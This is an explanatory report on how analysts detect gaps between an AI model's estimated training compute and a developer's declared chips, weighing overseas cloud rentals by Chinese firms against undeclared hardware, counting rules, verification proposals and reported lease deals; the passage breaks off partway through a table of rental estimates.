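# Rented Overseas Cloud Compute as an Explanation for Mismatches Between AI Models and Declared Chip Stocks

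## What is a chip-stock mismatch, and how can rented compute explain it?

A chip-stock mismatch is a gap between the computation used to train an AI model and the computation its developer's declared chips could have done. To find one, an analyst estimates how many arithmetic operations a released model's training needed and compares that with how many the declared chips could have performed in the time available. If the model needed far more, either the developer used other chips or one of the figures is wrong.

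Such a gap could have two very different explanations. The developer may have rented chips in a foreign data center, as Chinese companies have reportedly done in Southeast Asia and Japan, or the country may have undeclared chips. A government that mistakes one for the other either makes a false accusation or misses a hidden stockpile.

The chips are accelerators, processors built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's H100 and its newer B200 come up most often. A model is a huge collection of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training means feeding the model text in small fragments called tokens and adjusting the weights after each batch to improve its predictions. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes large training runs as using hundreds or thousands of accelerators, connected by fast links, for weeks or months to make thousands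 or millions of these adjustments. Training compute is the total number of operations (FLOP) this takes. *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, counts only the operations needed to train the final version of a system, excluding abandoned attempts and side experiments.

A developer can buy accelerators and run them in its own building or in a colocation data center, which leases out space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own servers. It can also rent accelerators from a big cloud company or a neocloud, a firm whose main business is renting them out. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes cloud rental as giving customers the use of chips over the internet from anywhere in the world, without physical access to them. For example, a Shanghai company with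 its own servers in a Malaysian colocation center owns chips outside China. If it rented cloud compute in Malaysia instead, it would own no chips. A count of hardware in China would miss the chips in both cases, and whose total they belong in depends on the counting rules.

### What a verifier would compare

In Shavit's scheme, the party checking compliance (the Verifier) has to know which chips the inspected party (the Prover) owns, because otherwise the Prover could secretly buy a large number and train on them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a hypothetical treaty under which each state would report the existence, locations, specifications and unique identifiers of its cutting-edge AI chips to an international organization. Inspectors could then visit the declared data centers and match identifiers against the inventory, as *Verification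 methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting". A data center keeps a registry of what its chips did, the verifier tests whether the registry is true, and the operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unaccounted for to hide a forbidden training run. A chip-stock mismatch appears when the verifier works in the other direction, starting with a finished model and finding too few recorded chip-hours to have produced it.

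*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates checking declared workloads on known clusters from finding undeclared clusters. A Malaysian data center that rents chips to a Chinese developer could pass both checks if Malaysia had declared the cluster and the operator had logged the workload truthfully. The chips would still be missing from any list that China drew up.

No international declaration of chip stocks exists today, and everything described above is a proposal. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would locate and track AI chips, but they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist. The meeting between Trump and Xi in November 2026 dealt with other matters. They agreed that humans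 should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how that will work. A channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents was not yet operational a few days before the summit, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). A chip inventory would require much more of both governments than the military agreement or the warning channel.

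A dispute about a mismatch today compares one estimate with another, because people use the best public estimate of what a country or company holds in place of a declaration. The choice of that estimate matters a lot. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share of the world's AI computing power at just over 5% at the end of 2025, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips and offshore cloud rentals, the two things in dispute. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an essay in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, reports a supply-side count by Aqib Zakaria of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents (total computing power expressed in units of one H100). His count accounts for smuggling reports and an estimate of Chinese access to Western clouds. The essay's own tally, based on workloads instead of chips, came to about 2.8 million, though its author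 allows that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel. Some rented and smuggled compute has therefore already been subtracted from a gap measured against Zakaria's total, but not from one measured against Epoch AI's ownership figure.

### From a released model to its training compute

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters. The usual formula is then:

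training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

According to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the six is the sum of about two operations per parameter to pass one token forward through the network and about four for the backward pass, which works out how to adjust the weights. Only active parameters count, because in a mixture-of-experts model each token goes through only a few of the model's many sub-networks. The six is approximate. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) uses a constant between 5 and 8, depending on the architecture, and defaults to 6 for the family that includes GPT and Llama.

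The number of training tokens is often hard to establish because developers increasingly release a model's weights but not its training data, as *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (2025) notes, citing Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1. An analyst has to take the token count from the developer's documentation, if it is there, or guess. A table in *ÜberWeb* (2026) shows how much the token count can affect training compute. It lists two models with 8 billion parameters each. One, from the company DatologyAI, was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The other, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 36 times as much.

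When no training token count is available for a model, people borrow one from another model. For Qwen3.5, *Limite 1B* (2026) assumes the 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for the earlier Qwen3, and its appendix calls the result "an estimate, not a measured total". The same appendix leaves reinforcement learning out of the total for its own model. In this later stage of training, the model writes many trial answers and the developer's software reinforces the good ones. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts a forward pass to write the answers, another to run them through a reference model, and the full training compute for the update. That adds up to roughly ten operations per parameter for every token of trial answers, and the number of trial answers cannot be determined from the weights. An estimate that covers only the initial training will therefore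 be too low for a model that had a lot of reinforcement learning.

If the developer keeps the size of the model secret too, Epoch AI can make a rougher estimate of training compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve through models whose training compute is public and uses the curve to find the compute that usually goes with a given score. Epoch AI attaches 90% confidence intervals to all its entries, a factor of 3 either way for those it rates "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative".

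However good the estimate, it is an estimate of quantity only. Weights do not record who owned the chips or where they stood.

### From chips to training compute

The supply side has its own formula:

supply = chips × days × 86,400 seconds × peak speed × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large runs, since chips spend much of their time waiting for memory or for each other. Developers sometimes publish part of the information needed to estimate a run's total compute. OpenAI reported that its ImageGPT model took roughly 2,500 days of V100 chip time (2,500 chip-days), and Epoch AI multiplied that by the V100's peak speed and an assumed utilization of 30% to get an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

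If an H100 has a peak of 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic and runs at 40% utilization, one chip-day provides 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 86,400, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

Suppose a developer releases a model with 250 billion active parameters, and analysts think it trained on 40 trillion tokens. Multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives an estimated training compute of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has declared 10,000 H100s and says the run lasted 90 days. Those chips could supply 900,000 chip-days, or about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The shortfall is 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about what another 9,500 H100s could supply over the same 90 days.

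This estimate favors the developer because it assumes every declared chip worked on nothing else for three months. If half of them were answering customers' queries, the shortfall would grow to about 14,500 chips.

The assumed utilization can determine whether there is a mismatch. Shavit rounds the H100 up to 10¹⁵ operations per second and assumes that a run uses all of it. The 10,000 declared chips could then have supplied 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the model needed. These assumptions suit his purpose, which was to find the smallest number of chips a cheat could get by with. Anyone who claims that a developer's declared chips *could not* have done the job needs to state the utilization they assume.

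### What could fill the gap

Six explanations are available for the missing 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

- Rental abroad. The developer had remote access to about 9,500 H100s, or to fewer chips of a faster kind. This is not an outlandish number: Tan cites a deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese provider.
- Undeclared domestic hardware. The same chips stood inside the country and off the books. They could be smuggled, or the developer could have bought them legally and never reported them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, and the gap in the example is under 2% of that.
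- A mixture of the two, in any proportion.
- An error in the estimate. If the model trained on 20 trillion tokens and not 40, it needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the declared chips cover it.
- A longer or more efficient run. At 40% utilization the declared chips would need about 175 days. To finish in 90 they would need 78%, which is well outside the usual range. But 140 days at 50% also closes the gap, and neither of those figures would look odd by itself.
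- Reuse of another model's weights or outputs.

Reused weights can also explain a mismatch, though they are easy to overlook. Epoch AI's totals include the compute behind any pretrained model that a developer used as a component. If the developer in the example further trained another company's published model, most of the 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP came from that company's chips, perhaps a year earlier, and no hardware is missing. Model cards, the fact sheets that developers publish with their models, may omit the base model, as *TokenPrint* (2026) observes. The weights themselves can help identify it. *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the statistical shape of a model's weight matrices forms mainly in the initial training and barely changes afterwards, and that Llama 3.1 and Tulu 3, which other developers built from it, overlap almost perfectly. *TokenPrint* uses a different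 comparison method, and its similarity scores across 32 models followed the family relationships that the developers had documented.

Reuse of outputs, where a developer trains its model on text that a stronger model wrote, can inflate an estimate of training compute based on benchmark scores, because the new model may score like one trained with far more compute. It doesn't affect the formula, because the developer's chips still have to process every token. So this explanation deserves the most weight when someone has inferred the training compute from performance, and little weight when they have calculated it from parameters and tokens.

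How seriously to take the gap in the example depends on the error bars on the compute estimate. Even with Epoch AI's narrowest band, a factor of 3, the true figure could lie anywhere from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the low end there is no gap, and at the high end the developer is short by about 48,500 H100s. A twofold mismatch is therefore weak evidence of anything. A tenfold mismatch would be hard to explain by error in a "confident" estimate, though a "speculative" estimate could be off by that much.

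### The residual

Suppose that some of the rental comes to light: invoices show that the developer rented 6,000 H100s in Malaysia for the full 90 days. At 40% utilization they supplied about 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. What remains is the residual, the training compute still unexplained after subtracting declared chips and documented rentals:

residual = inferred training compute − supply from declared chips − supply from documented rentals

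In the example, the residual is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 3,500 H100s running for 90 days. This includes any rentals that left no paper trail and any errors in the estimate, so it doesn't show that 3,500 chips are hidden. If the model's true training compute was 18% lower than the analysts estimated, the residual is zero.

This is why the question is usually how much compute each source supplied, rather than which source supplied it. Proof that a developer rented chips abroad does not rule out undeclared chips at home, and smuggled servers found in a warehouse may not have been used for the model in question. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, a Financial Times report from 2025, describes Alibaba and ByteDance training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centers, while DeepSeek trained at home. The report also says that Chinese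 tech giants are not allowed to move private data out of the country, so they have to do any customization on a Chinese client's data in China. One model can therefore easily use chip-days from both places.

A residual of zero means that known chips were enough for this one model. The developer could still have had undeclared hardware and used it for something else.

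## In whose total do rented chips belong?

The size of a residual depends on which chips the declaration had to list, and for chips outside the developer's country that isn't obvious. There are three ways to count a country's chips:

- By territory. The total is every accelerator inside the country's borders, whoever owns it.
- By ownership. The total is every accelerator to which the country's government, companies or residents hold title, wherever it stands.
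- By use. The total is the computing that the country's developers command, whoever owns the chips and wherever they stand. To command a chip is to decide what it runs. Someone in Jakarta who types a question into a Chinese company's chatbot does not command the chips that answer it.

The developer in the earlier example had 10,000 H100s at home and needed about 9,500 more for 90 days. Suppose it rented them in Malaysia from a Malaysian company. China would have 10,000 chips behind the model if they were counted by territory or by ownership, and 19,500 if they were counted by use, which would remove the mismatch. If the developer had instead bought the 9,500 chips, put them in a Malaysian colocation center and done the same training run, the ownership count would also be 19,500, and only the territorial count would show a mismatch.

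A counting rule can also hide a mismatch. Suppose the developer's model took 19,500 H100s to train. The developer owns that many in Shanghai but rents 4,000 of them to a customer in Korea. Counting by territory or by ownership gives 19,500, which looks like enough. But the developer had only 15,500 to train with, so the remaining 4,000 chips' worth of work came from other chips.

The public estimates already mix counting by ownership with counting by use. Epoch AI counts China's chips by ownership, while Aqib Zakaria's estimate includes access to Western clouds, which belongs in a count by use.

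### Five hard cases

If every country follows the same rule, most chips are counted exactly once. Double counts (two countries list the same chips) and gaps (no country lists them) usually arise when countries follow different rules. For each case, the table below shows which country would list the chips under each rule, then a combination of rules that produces a double count and one that produces a gap.

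| Case | Territory | Ownership | Use | Double count | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Japanese company's chips in Japan, all leased to one Chinese developer | Japan | Japan | China | Japan counts by territory or ownership, China by use | Japan counts by use, China by territory or ownership |
| A Chinese company's own servers in a Malaysian colocation hall | Malaysia | China | China | Malaysia counts by territory, China by ownership or use | Malaysia counts by ownership or use, China by territory |
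| A Malaysian company's chips in Malaysia, rented by a Singapore subsidiary for its Beijing parent | Malaysia | Malaysia | Singapore or China | All count by use; Singapore treats the subsidiary as the user, China the parent | All count by use; Singapore treats the parent as the user, China the subsidiary |
| A Singapore company's chips in Shanghai, rented to a Chinese developer | China | Singapore | China | China counts by territory or use, Singapore by ownership | China counts by ownership, Singapore by territory or use |
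| A Chinese company's own servers, moved from Shanghai to Malaysia on July 1 | China, then Malaysia | China | China | Both count by territory, and each lists every chip it hosted that year | Both count by territory, Malaysia in June and China in December |

The Japanese lease resembles Tencent's reported arrangement with the Japanese company Datasection.

The Singapore subsidiary and the moving servers complicate the count even when every country follows the same rule. Counting by use requires a definition of the user, which could be the company that signed the contract or the parent that wanted the computing. Counting by territory requires a date. A common date prevents double counting but can still lead to the wrong conclusion about a model, because a chip counted in Malaysia in December may have spent half the year training that model in Shanghai. Counting chip-days fixes this. If 1,000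 chips leave Shanghai on July 1 and start work in Malaysia the same day, China gets 181,000 chip-days for the year and Malaysia gets 184,000.

### What each rule costs

Counting chips by territory is the easiest rule to check, because inspectors can visit a building and count the chips inside, and the host country has legal authority over the building. *Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, describes a way of governing AI through the states that host the chips.

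Under the hypothetical treaty in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, each state answers for the chips in its territory and may keep data-center-quality chips only at production, storage and disposal sites, in data centers, or in transit for a limited time. An operator might claim that the chips an inspector asks to see left yesterday, so the proposal suggests a minimum stay at each site. Scher and Thiergart also discuss a remote alternative in which a chip exchanges signals with servers around the world and the response times show roughly where it is. They warn that anyone who extracted the chip's private key could fake its location.

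None of this shows whose model a chip is training, so even an accurate territorial declaration from China would not explain a model trained on chips rented in Malaysia. If a treaty also capped each country's total, the chips used for Chinese training runs would count against Malaysia's cap.

Counting chips by owner gives China the Chinese company's servers in the Malaysian hall but none of the leased chips. The count must also specify whether it means the owner of the chips or of the data center. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, in *人工智能计算主权*, a study of which countries control AI computing, look at the nationality of the companies that own the data centers. In a colocation hall, that company could be a Malaysian landlord while the chips belong to a tenant from Shanghai. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a stricter test, under which data centers must be on a country's territory and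 run by domestically owned cloud companies. On that test, none of the chips in the table would count toward China except those in the moving servers before July.

Shell companies are a bigger problem for a count by ownership. A developer can buy chips through a Singapore company that a Hong Kong company owns, and an inspector can't identify either company by inspecting the server. Even if every shareholder is known, someone has to decide whether a chip counts toward China's total when its owner is 40% Chinese-owned. US export rules involve similar choices and contain both an ownership test and a majority-user test.

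Assigning chips to whoever uses them is the only rule that helps explain a model, since training compute comes from the chips a developer ran, whether or not it owned them. But inspecting a server doesn't show who is using it. That evidence is in the provider's customer records, and the provider may be in a country with no obligation to the verifier. The rule also has to specify who counts as the user when a customer resells its computing, and how to treat chips that a customer reserved but left idle. Idle chips should be excluded when explaining an existing model but included when judging what a country could train next year.

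According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which describes US law as of July 2026, the US government may in future need to verify how much computing foreign cloud providers supply to customers. It would have to do so if it limited how much those providers could sell. The paper classes this as a form of end-use verification, alongside checks on what buyers do with exported chips.

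### How Europe counted tanks abroad

Arms-control negotiators faced a similar problem in 1990, when American tanks were stationed in Germany and Soviet tanks in Poland. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, armored combat vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals. For individual states, it mainly counted equipment by owner. Under the text in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993), each state reported its own holdings, unit by unit, with the coordinates of each unit's peacetime location. An American tank in Germany therefore appeared in the American declaration with a German location, and it counted toward the United States' total, which could not exceed the single-state limit of 13,300 tanks.

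Some limits also depended on location, but these applied to alliances. Each side could have no more than 7,500 tanks in active units in a central zone that included Germany, Poland and the Low Countries, whichever member owned them. No state could station forces in another without the host's agreement. For certain temporary deployments in the outer regions, the sending and receiving states each had to notify all the others at the start and again within 30 days of withdrawal. This let other governments compare two accounts of the same movement. Equipment crossing the area to a destination outside it was exempt for up to seven days.

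By 1999 the Warsaw Pact was gone, and limits for two alliances no longer made sense. The OSCE's *Agreement on Adaptation of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1999), signed by thirty states, would have replaced them with national and territorial ceilings for individual states. An American tank in Germany would have counted toward both the American national ceiling and Germany's territorial ceiling. Aircraft and helicopters would have counted only toward the owner's national ceiling. Ground equipment in transit would have been exempt from the territorial ceilings for up to 21 days in any one country and 42 days overall. The agreement never entered into force, so there is no record of how well these counting rules would have worked.

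The deliberate double entry is worth copying for chips. Listing the same chip under both its host and its owner does no harm as long as nobody adds the host and owner totals together.

The comparison is weaker when it comes to who uses the equipment. An army normally commands the tanks it owns, so the treaty didn't need a separate count of users. It didn't have to deal with anything like a company in Shanghai running 9,500 machines in Malaysia over a network. A transit limit would also not cover a change of customer, because a cloud provider can reassign the same chips in an afternoon without moving them.

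### Combining two declarations

In a combined declaration, the host would list each chip's identifier, location and owner, along with the chip-days each customer received. The developer would list the chip-days it used at every site, at home and abroad. A verifier could use these entries to calculate a total under any of the three rules, and the identifiers would prevent a chip from being counted twice in the same total.

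The two reports also check each other. For any site:

chips × days = customers' chip-days + host's own chip-days + idle chip-days

Suppose a Malaysian site has 12,000 H100s, which can supply 1,080,000 chip-days over 90 days. The Shanghai developer reports using 855,000 of them, and two other customers report 180,000 and 162,000. The total is 1,197,000, which is 117,000 more than the site could have supplied even if no chip was ever idle. If the chip count is right, at least one customer has overstated its use, and the total overstatement is equivalent to at least 1,300 chips running for the full 90 days.

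A developer with undeclared chips at home has a motive to overstate how much it rented in Malaysia, because it can then attribute the work of those chips to the rental. Adding up developers' claims reveals the overstatement only if the site was nearly full. At a half-empty site, the developer could claim the idle chips, though the host would have to report the same false figure. If the host instead reports selling 855,000 chip-days to a Singapore company and no developer claims them, the verifier should find out who owns that company.

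All of this depends on the host country's cooperation. If Malaysia stays outside the agreement, the verifier's only evidence of the rental is the developer's own claim, which is what it needs to check.

### Rented chips in the verification proposals

Some proposals already put part of the reporting duty on the host. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the operator of a declared cluster reports its chips' workloads and operations. When chips are rented, the operator is the cloud provider, so that report could supply the host's half of a combined declaration. Whether the report identified the developer would depend on how much the provider knew about its customer.

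*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use devices attached from outside: taps on the network between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. For a rented cluster, the monitoring devices would have to be installed in the Malaysian provider's building, so the Chinese government could not agree to them on its own. The interviews and whistleblower programs could draw on more people, because both the provider's technicians and the developer's engineers know something about the run.

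Shavit's scheme requires different evidence from the chip owner and the developer, although his overview treats them as one party. Firmware on the owner's chips occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in memory. The developer keeps a transcript of the training, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The verifier checks that retraining from the transcript would produce the snapshots. If a developer in Shanghai rented chips in Malaysia, the verifier would need access to the transcript in Shanghai and the snapshots from Malaysia. A match would be very strong evidence that the developer trained the model on the rented chips. If the developer had instead used hidden chips at home, it would have a transcript but no matching snapshots from Malaysia.

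*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a scheme with two data centers whose hardware both sides have checked. The inspected party runs its computations in one, presumably on its own territory, and produces cryptographic commitments, which fix what the data was without revealing it. The second center, on neutral territory, tests the data against those commitments. The inspected party controls its own hardware throughout, but a tenant does not control the hardware it rents. For the scheme to cover a rental, the cloud provider would have to let both sides check its machines and install whatever produces the commitments.

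As a highly speculative option for militaries, Harack and colleagues also suggest sealing chips in a shipping container that a verifier monitors continuously without knowing where it is. The verifier could then know what the chips were doing but not whose territory they were in.

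## What overseas rentals by Chinese developers have been reported, and how large are they?

No host country publishes the customer records that a combined declaration would contain. Outsiders know about Chinese rentals mainly from newspaper reports that quote unnamed people, and from a few company filings. The reported deals range from about 2,300 to about 100,000 accelerators, mostly in Southeast Asia. In total, Chinese companies rent around a million H100-equivalents abroad, according to the best estimates.

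Most of the deals involve two generations of Nvidia accelerators. The older, Hopper, includes the H100 and H200. The newer, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China. Until November 2026, US rules let Chinese companies use either generation in data centers outside China.

### Long leases

Usually a foreign company owns the chips and a Chinese developer reserves them for years. Tan expects much of the new capacity in Southeast Asia to serve Chinese customers who have signed up for five to seven years.

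The Financial Times article about Alibaba and ByteDance, which The Irish Times carried in November 2025, describes leases of this kind. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times that offshore training had grown steadily since April 2025, when the US restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. Neither company commented. The article is decent evidence that the practice exists, but it gives no chip counts, so it doesn't show how large the rentals are.

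Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report from early 2026 about a ByteDance deal in Malaysia. Aolani Cloud planned to install 500 racks of 72 B200s each, 36,000 chips in all, and lease them to ByteDance. The hardware would cost about $2.5 billion, but Aolani owned only about $100 million worth at the time, and it was unclear who would pay for the rest. ByteDance was also considering another cluster of over 7,000 B200s in Indonesia.

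Aolani has leased H100 servers to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Aolani said publicly that its customers don't own the chips or have any claim on them, which would make this a rental rather than colocation. The H100 lease was already running when the Journal published its report, but the 36,000 B200s were still only planned.

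The largest reported lease, Tencent's from Oracle, may never have started. Tencent agreed to rent about 100,000 chips in several Southeast Asian data centers for five years, at a price of about $7 billion with around 30% upfront, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026), a Reuters summary of a Financial Times report. Five weeks later, the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the contract after US officials objected. Business Standard's *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026) adds that officials from Tencent's home province had visited Tencent and asked it to support Chinese chips. Reuters could not immediately verify either report, and neither company has given a start date.

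Neither Tencent nor Oracle has named the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* calculates a price of about $1.60 per chip-hour. One-year H100 contracts cost about $2.80 per chip-hour in August 2026, and a Japanese company charged $3.09 for B200s on a three-year contract. The low price suggests Hopper chips, although a bulk discount could also explain it.

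INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, is the smallest case with a chip count. Tan recounts a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the company was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science.

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, sought to rent compute in Europe and Indonesia. CNBC reported that it was in talks with at least one European data center about leasing clusters of 8,000 or more accelerators. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says it mainly wanted them for inference (running a finished model for users), though it also asked about training. In Indonesia, Moonshot signed a $150 million contract for B300s that were due to start operating as early as 2027, but withdrew in November 2026, after the new US rule on remote access. The Jakarta Post attributes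 this to The Information, which cited two people with direct knowledge of the deal. Moonshot had agreed to pay about half the price upfront, compared with a typical 15%.

None of these accounts includes the number of B300s Moonshot would have had. At $3.09 per chip-hour, $150 million would rent about 1,850 chips for three years or 5,500 for one year.

### Deals through a third company

Tencent's Japanese deal involves at least one intermediary. Datasection, a Japanese company that used to work in marketing, owns the chips, and Tencent reportedly gets access to them through a Tokyo company called NowNaw.

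Tan describes the deal as 15,000 B200s from a Japanese provider, but ServerNews, a Russian technology site that summarized the Financial Times report of December 2025, says the provider, Datasection, bought 5,000 B200s for a site near Osaka and announced a first batch of 10,000 B300s for Sydney. Tencent was the only user of the Osaka site and had reportedly reserved most of the 15,000 chips for three years. ServerNews also mentions a five-year contract with a "major client", apparently for Sydney. Datasection can end the agreements if US rules change.

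Datasection's figures support the reported size of the Osaka cluster, though the company has not named Tencent as the customer and that identification still comes from unnamed sources. Running 5,000 chips around the clock for three years gives 131.4 million chip-hours. At the $3.09 per chip-hour in Datasection's 2025 filing, that costs $406 million, the value of the contract the company signed in July 2025. One customer was therefore paying for continuous use of all 5,000 chips. This is the best confirmation available for any of the clusters.

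Oracle's filings are less useful. Tom's Hardware found $11.4 billion of customer prepayments in Oracle's report for June to August 2026, but Oracle did not name the customers.

It is unclear whether all the chips bought by Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, stayed outside China. The company has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth from Nvidia, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, and at one point planned to rent 68.4 megawatts of data center capacity in Malaysia. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* cites Bloomberg reporting that suggests Megaspeed's Malaysian data centers hold tens of thousands fewer chips than it imported. The US Justice and Commerce Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation into possible smuggling.

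Megaspeed denies illegally diverting chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a Reuters report. The report also describes Singapore business filings showing that Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary, provided financing to Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company linked to Megaspeed. The financing doesn't show that Alibaba trained anything on Speedmatrix's chips.

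Megaspeed's purchase from Nvidia would look the same whether the chips were still in Malaysia or someone had shipped them to Shanghai.

Aivres, a server company, was to provide Aolani's B200s for the ByteDance deal. Dhar, in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, reports that Aivres is a subsidiary of a sanctioned Chinese firm and also exported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to Megaspeed. This link is a reason to count the chips in Malaysia before treating them as rented compute, though it isn't evidence that Aolani diverted any.

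### Owned servers and short rentals

There is little public evidence of Chinese developers putting their own servers in foreign data centers, but ByteDance and Alibaba have tried to. A US House disclosure on November 19, 2026, showed that they had applied for 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centers in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, returned the applications without approving any. ChinaTalk calculates that the chips would have supplied roughly as much computing power as Chinese companies rent abroad in total.

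Chinese developers' foreign subsidiaries could also be using the rented chips. According to The Decoder, ByteDance has large AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. These teams could train models on chips in Malaysia without anyone in China logging in.

Short rentals get less press coverage. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data and rented servers with Nvidia chips there. The OECD's *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad* describes the episode in an AI-generated summary that gives no company name or chip count. The episode shows that a developer can get a large dataset to a rented cluster without sending it over a network.

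Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much computing Chinese customers rent by the hour. While researching his April 2026 estimate for ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria heard many stories of Chinese customers persistently asking neoclouds for computing, but he could not find out how many neoclouds agreed. He also asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their computing served companies headquartered in China, but none would tell him.

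### What the reported clusters could do

The table below converts chip counts into training compute, assuming that each cluster spends 90 days on a single training run at 40% utilization. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's peak speed as 1,979 teraFLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic, twice the 16-bit speed of 989 teraFLOP/s used earlier. At the 16-bit speed, an H100 supplies about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP over the 90 days. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast and supplies about 7.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. The table counts every Blackwell chip as a B200.

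| Cluster | Chips | Reported use | Status when reported | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 Blackwell | Training for finance and science | In use | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent, Osaka | 5,000 B200 | Not specified | In use | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Tencent, Sydney | 10,000 B300 | Not specified | Announced | 7.7 × 10²⁵ |
| ByteDance, Indonesia | 7,000 B200 | Not specified | Under consideration | 5.4 × 10²⁵ |
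| Moonshot, Europe | 8,000 Blackwell | Mainly serving users | In talks | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 B200 | Research and overseas users | Planned | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Tencent, Oracle sites | 100,000, type unknown | AI development generally | Cancelled | 3.1 × 10²⁶ if H100s, 7.7 × 10²⁶ if B200s |

A run in 8-bit arithmetic could get up to twice as much computation from the same chips, which would make these estimates too low. They are more likely to be too high, because a company that leases a cluster for years will also use it for experiments and for answering users' queries. The Insider recounts a Financial Times report that Chinese companies rent abroad mainly for training. But only two clusters in the table were in use: INF Tech's, which was for specialized systems, and Tencent's in Osaka, whose purpose is unknown.

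Tan mentions an argument that remote access may matter little for individual renters, since INF Tech's 2,300 chips could fine-tune a frontier model (give a finished model further training) but are "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. This is roughly right for the largest American models. Outside analysts estimate that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. INF Tech's cluster would need about seven years to supply that much compute, and a cluster would have to be 28 times as large to supply it in 90 days.

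But many important models are much smaller. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens for its V3 model, which implies 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. INF Tech's 2,300 chips could perform that much computation in 17 days. They could also supply about 60% of the 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP gap in the opening example.

### How much do Chinese companies rent in total?

The main estimates from 2026 are:

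| Estimate | H100-equivalents rented abroad | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Zakaria, April | 1.03 million (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) | Simulation of individual clusters, plus an allowance for undiscovered ones |
| King, May | Between 670,000 and 9 million | Reported rentals as the minimum, all commercially rentable chips as the maximum |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | About 1 million | Part of a count of all Chinese computing |
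| ChinaTalk, November | About 1.2 million | Model of installed clusters with more than 2,000 chips |

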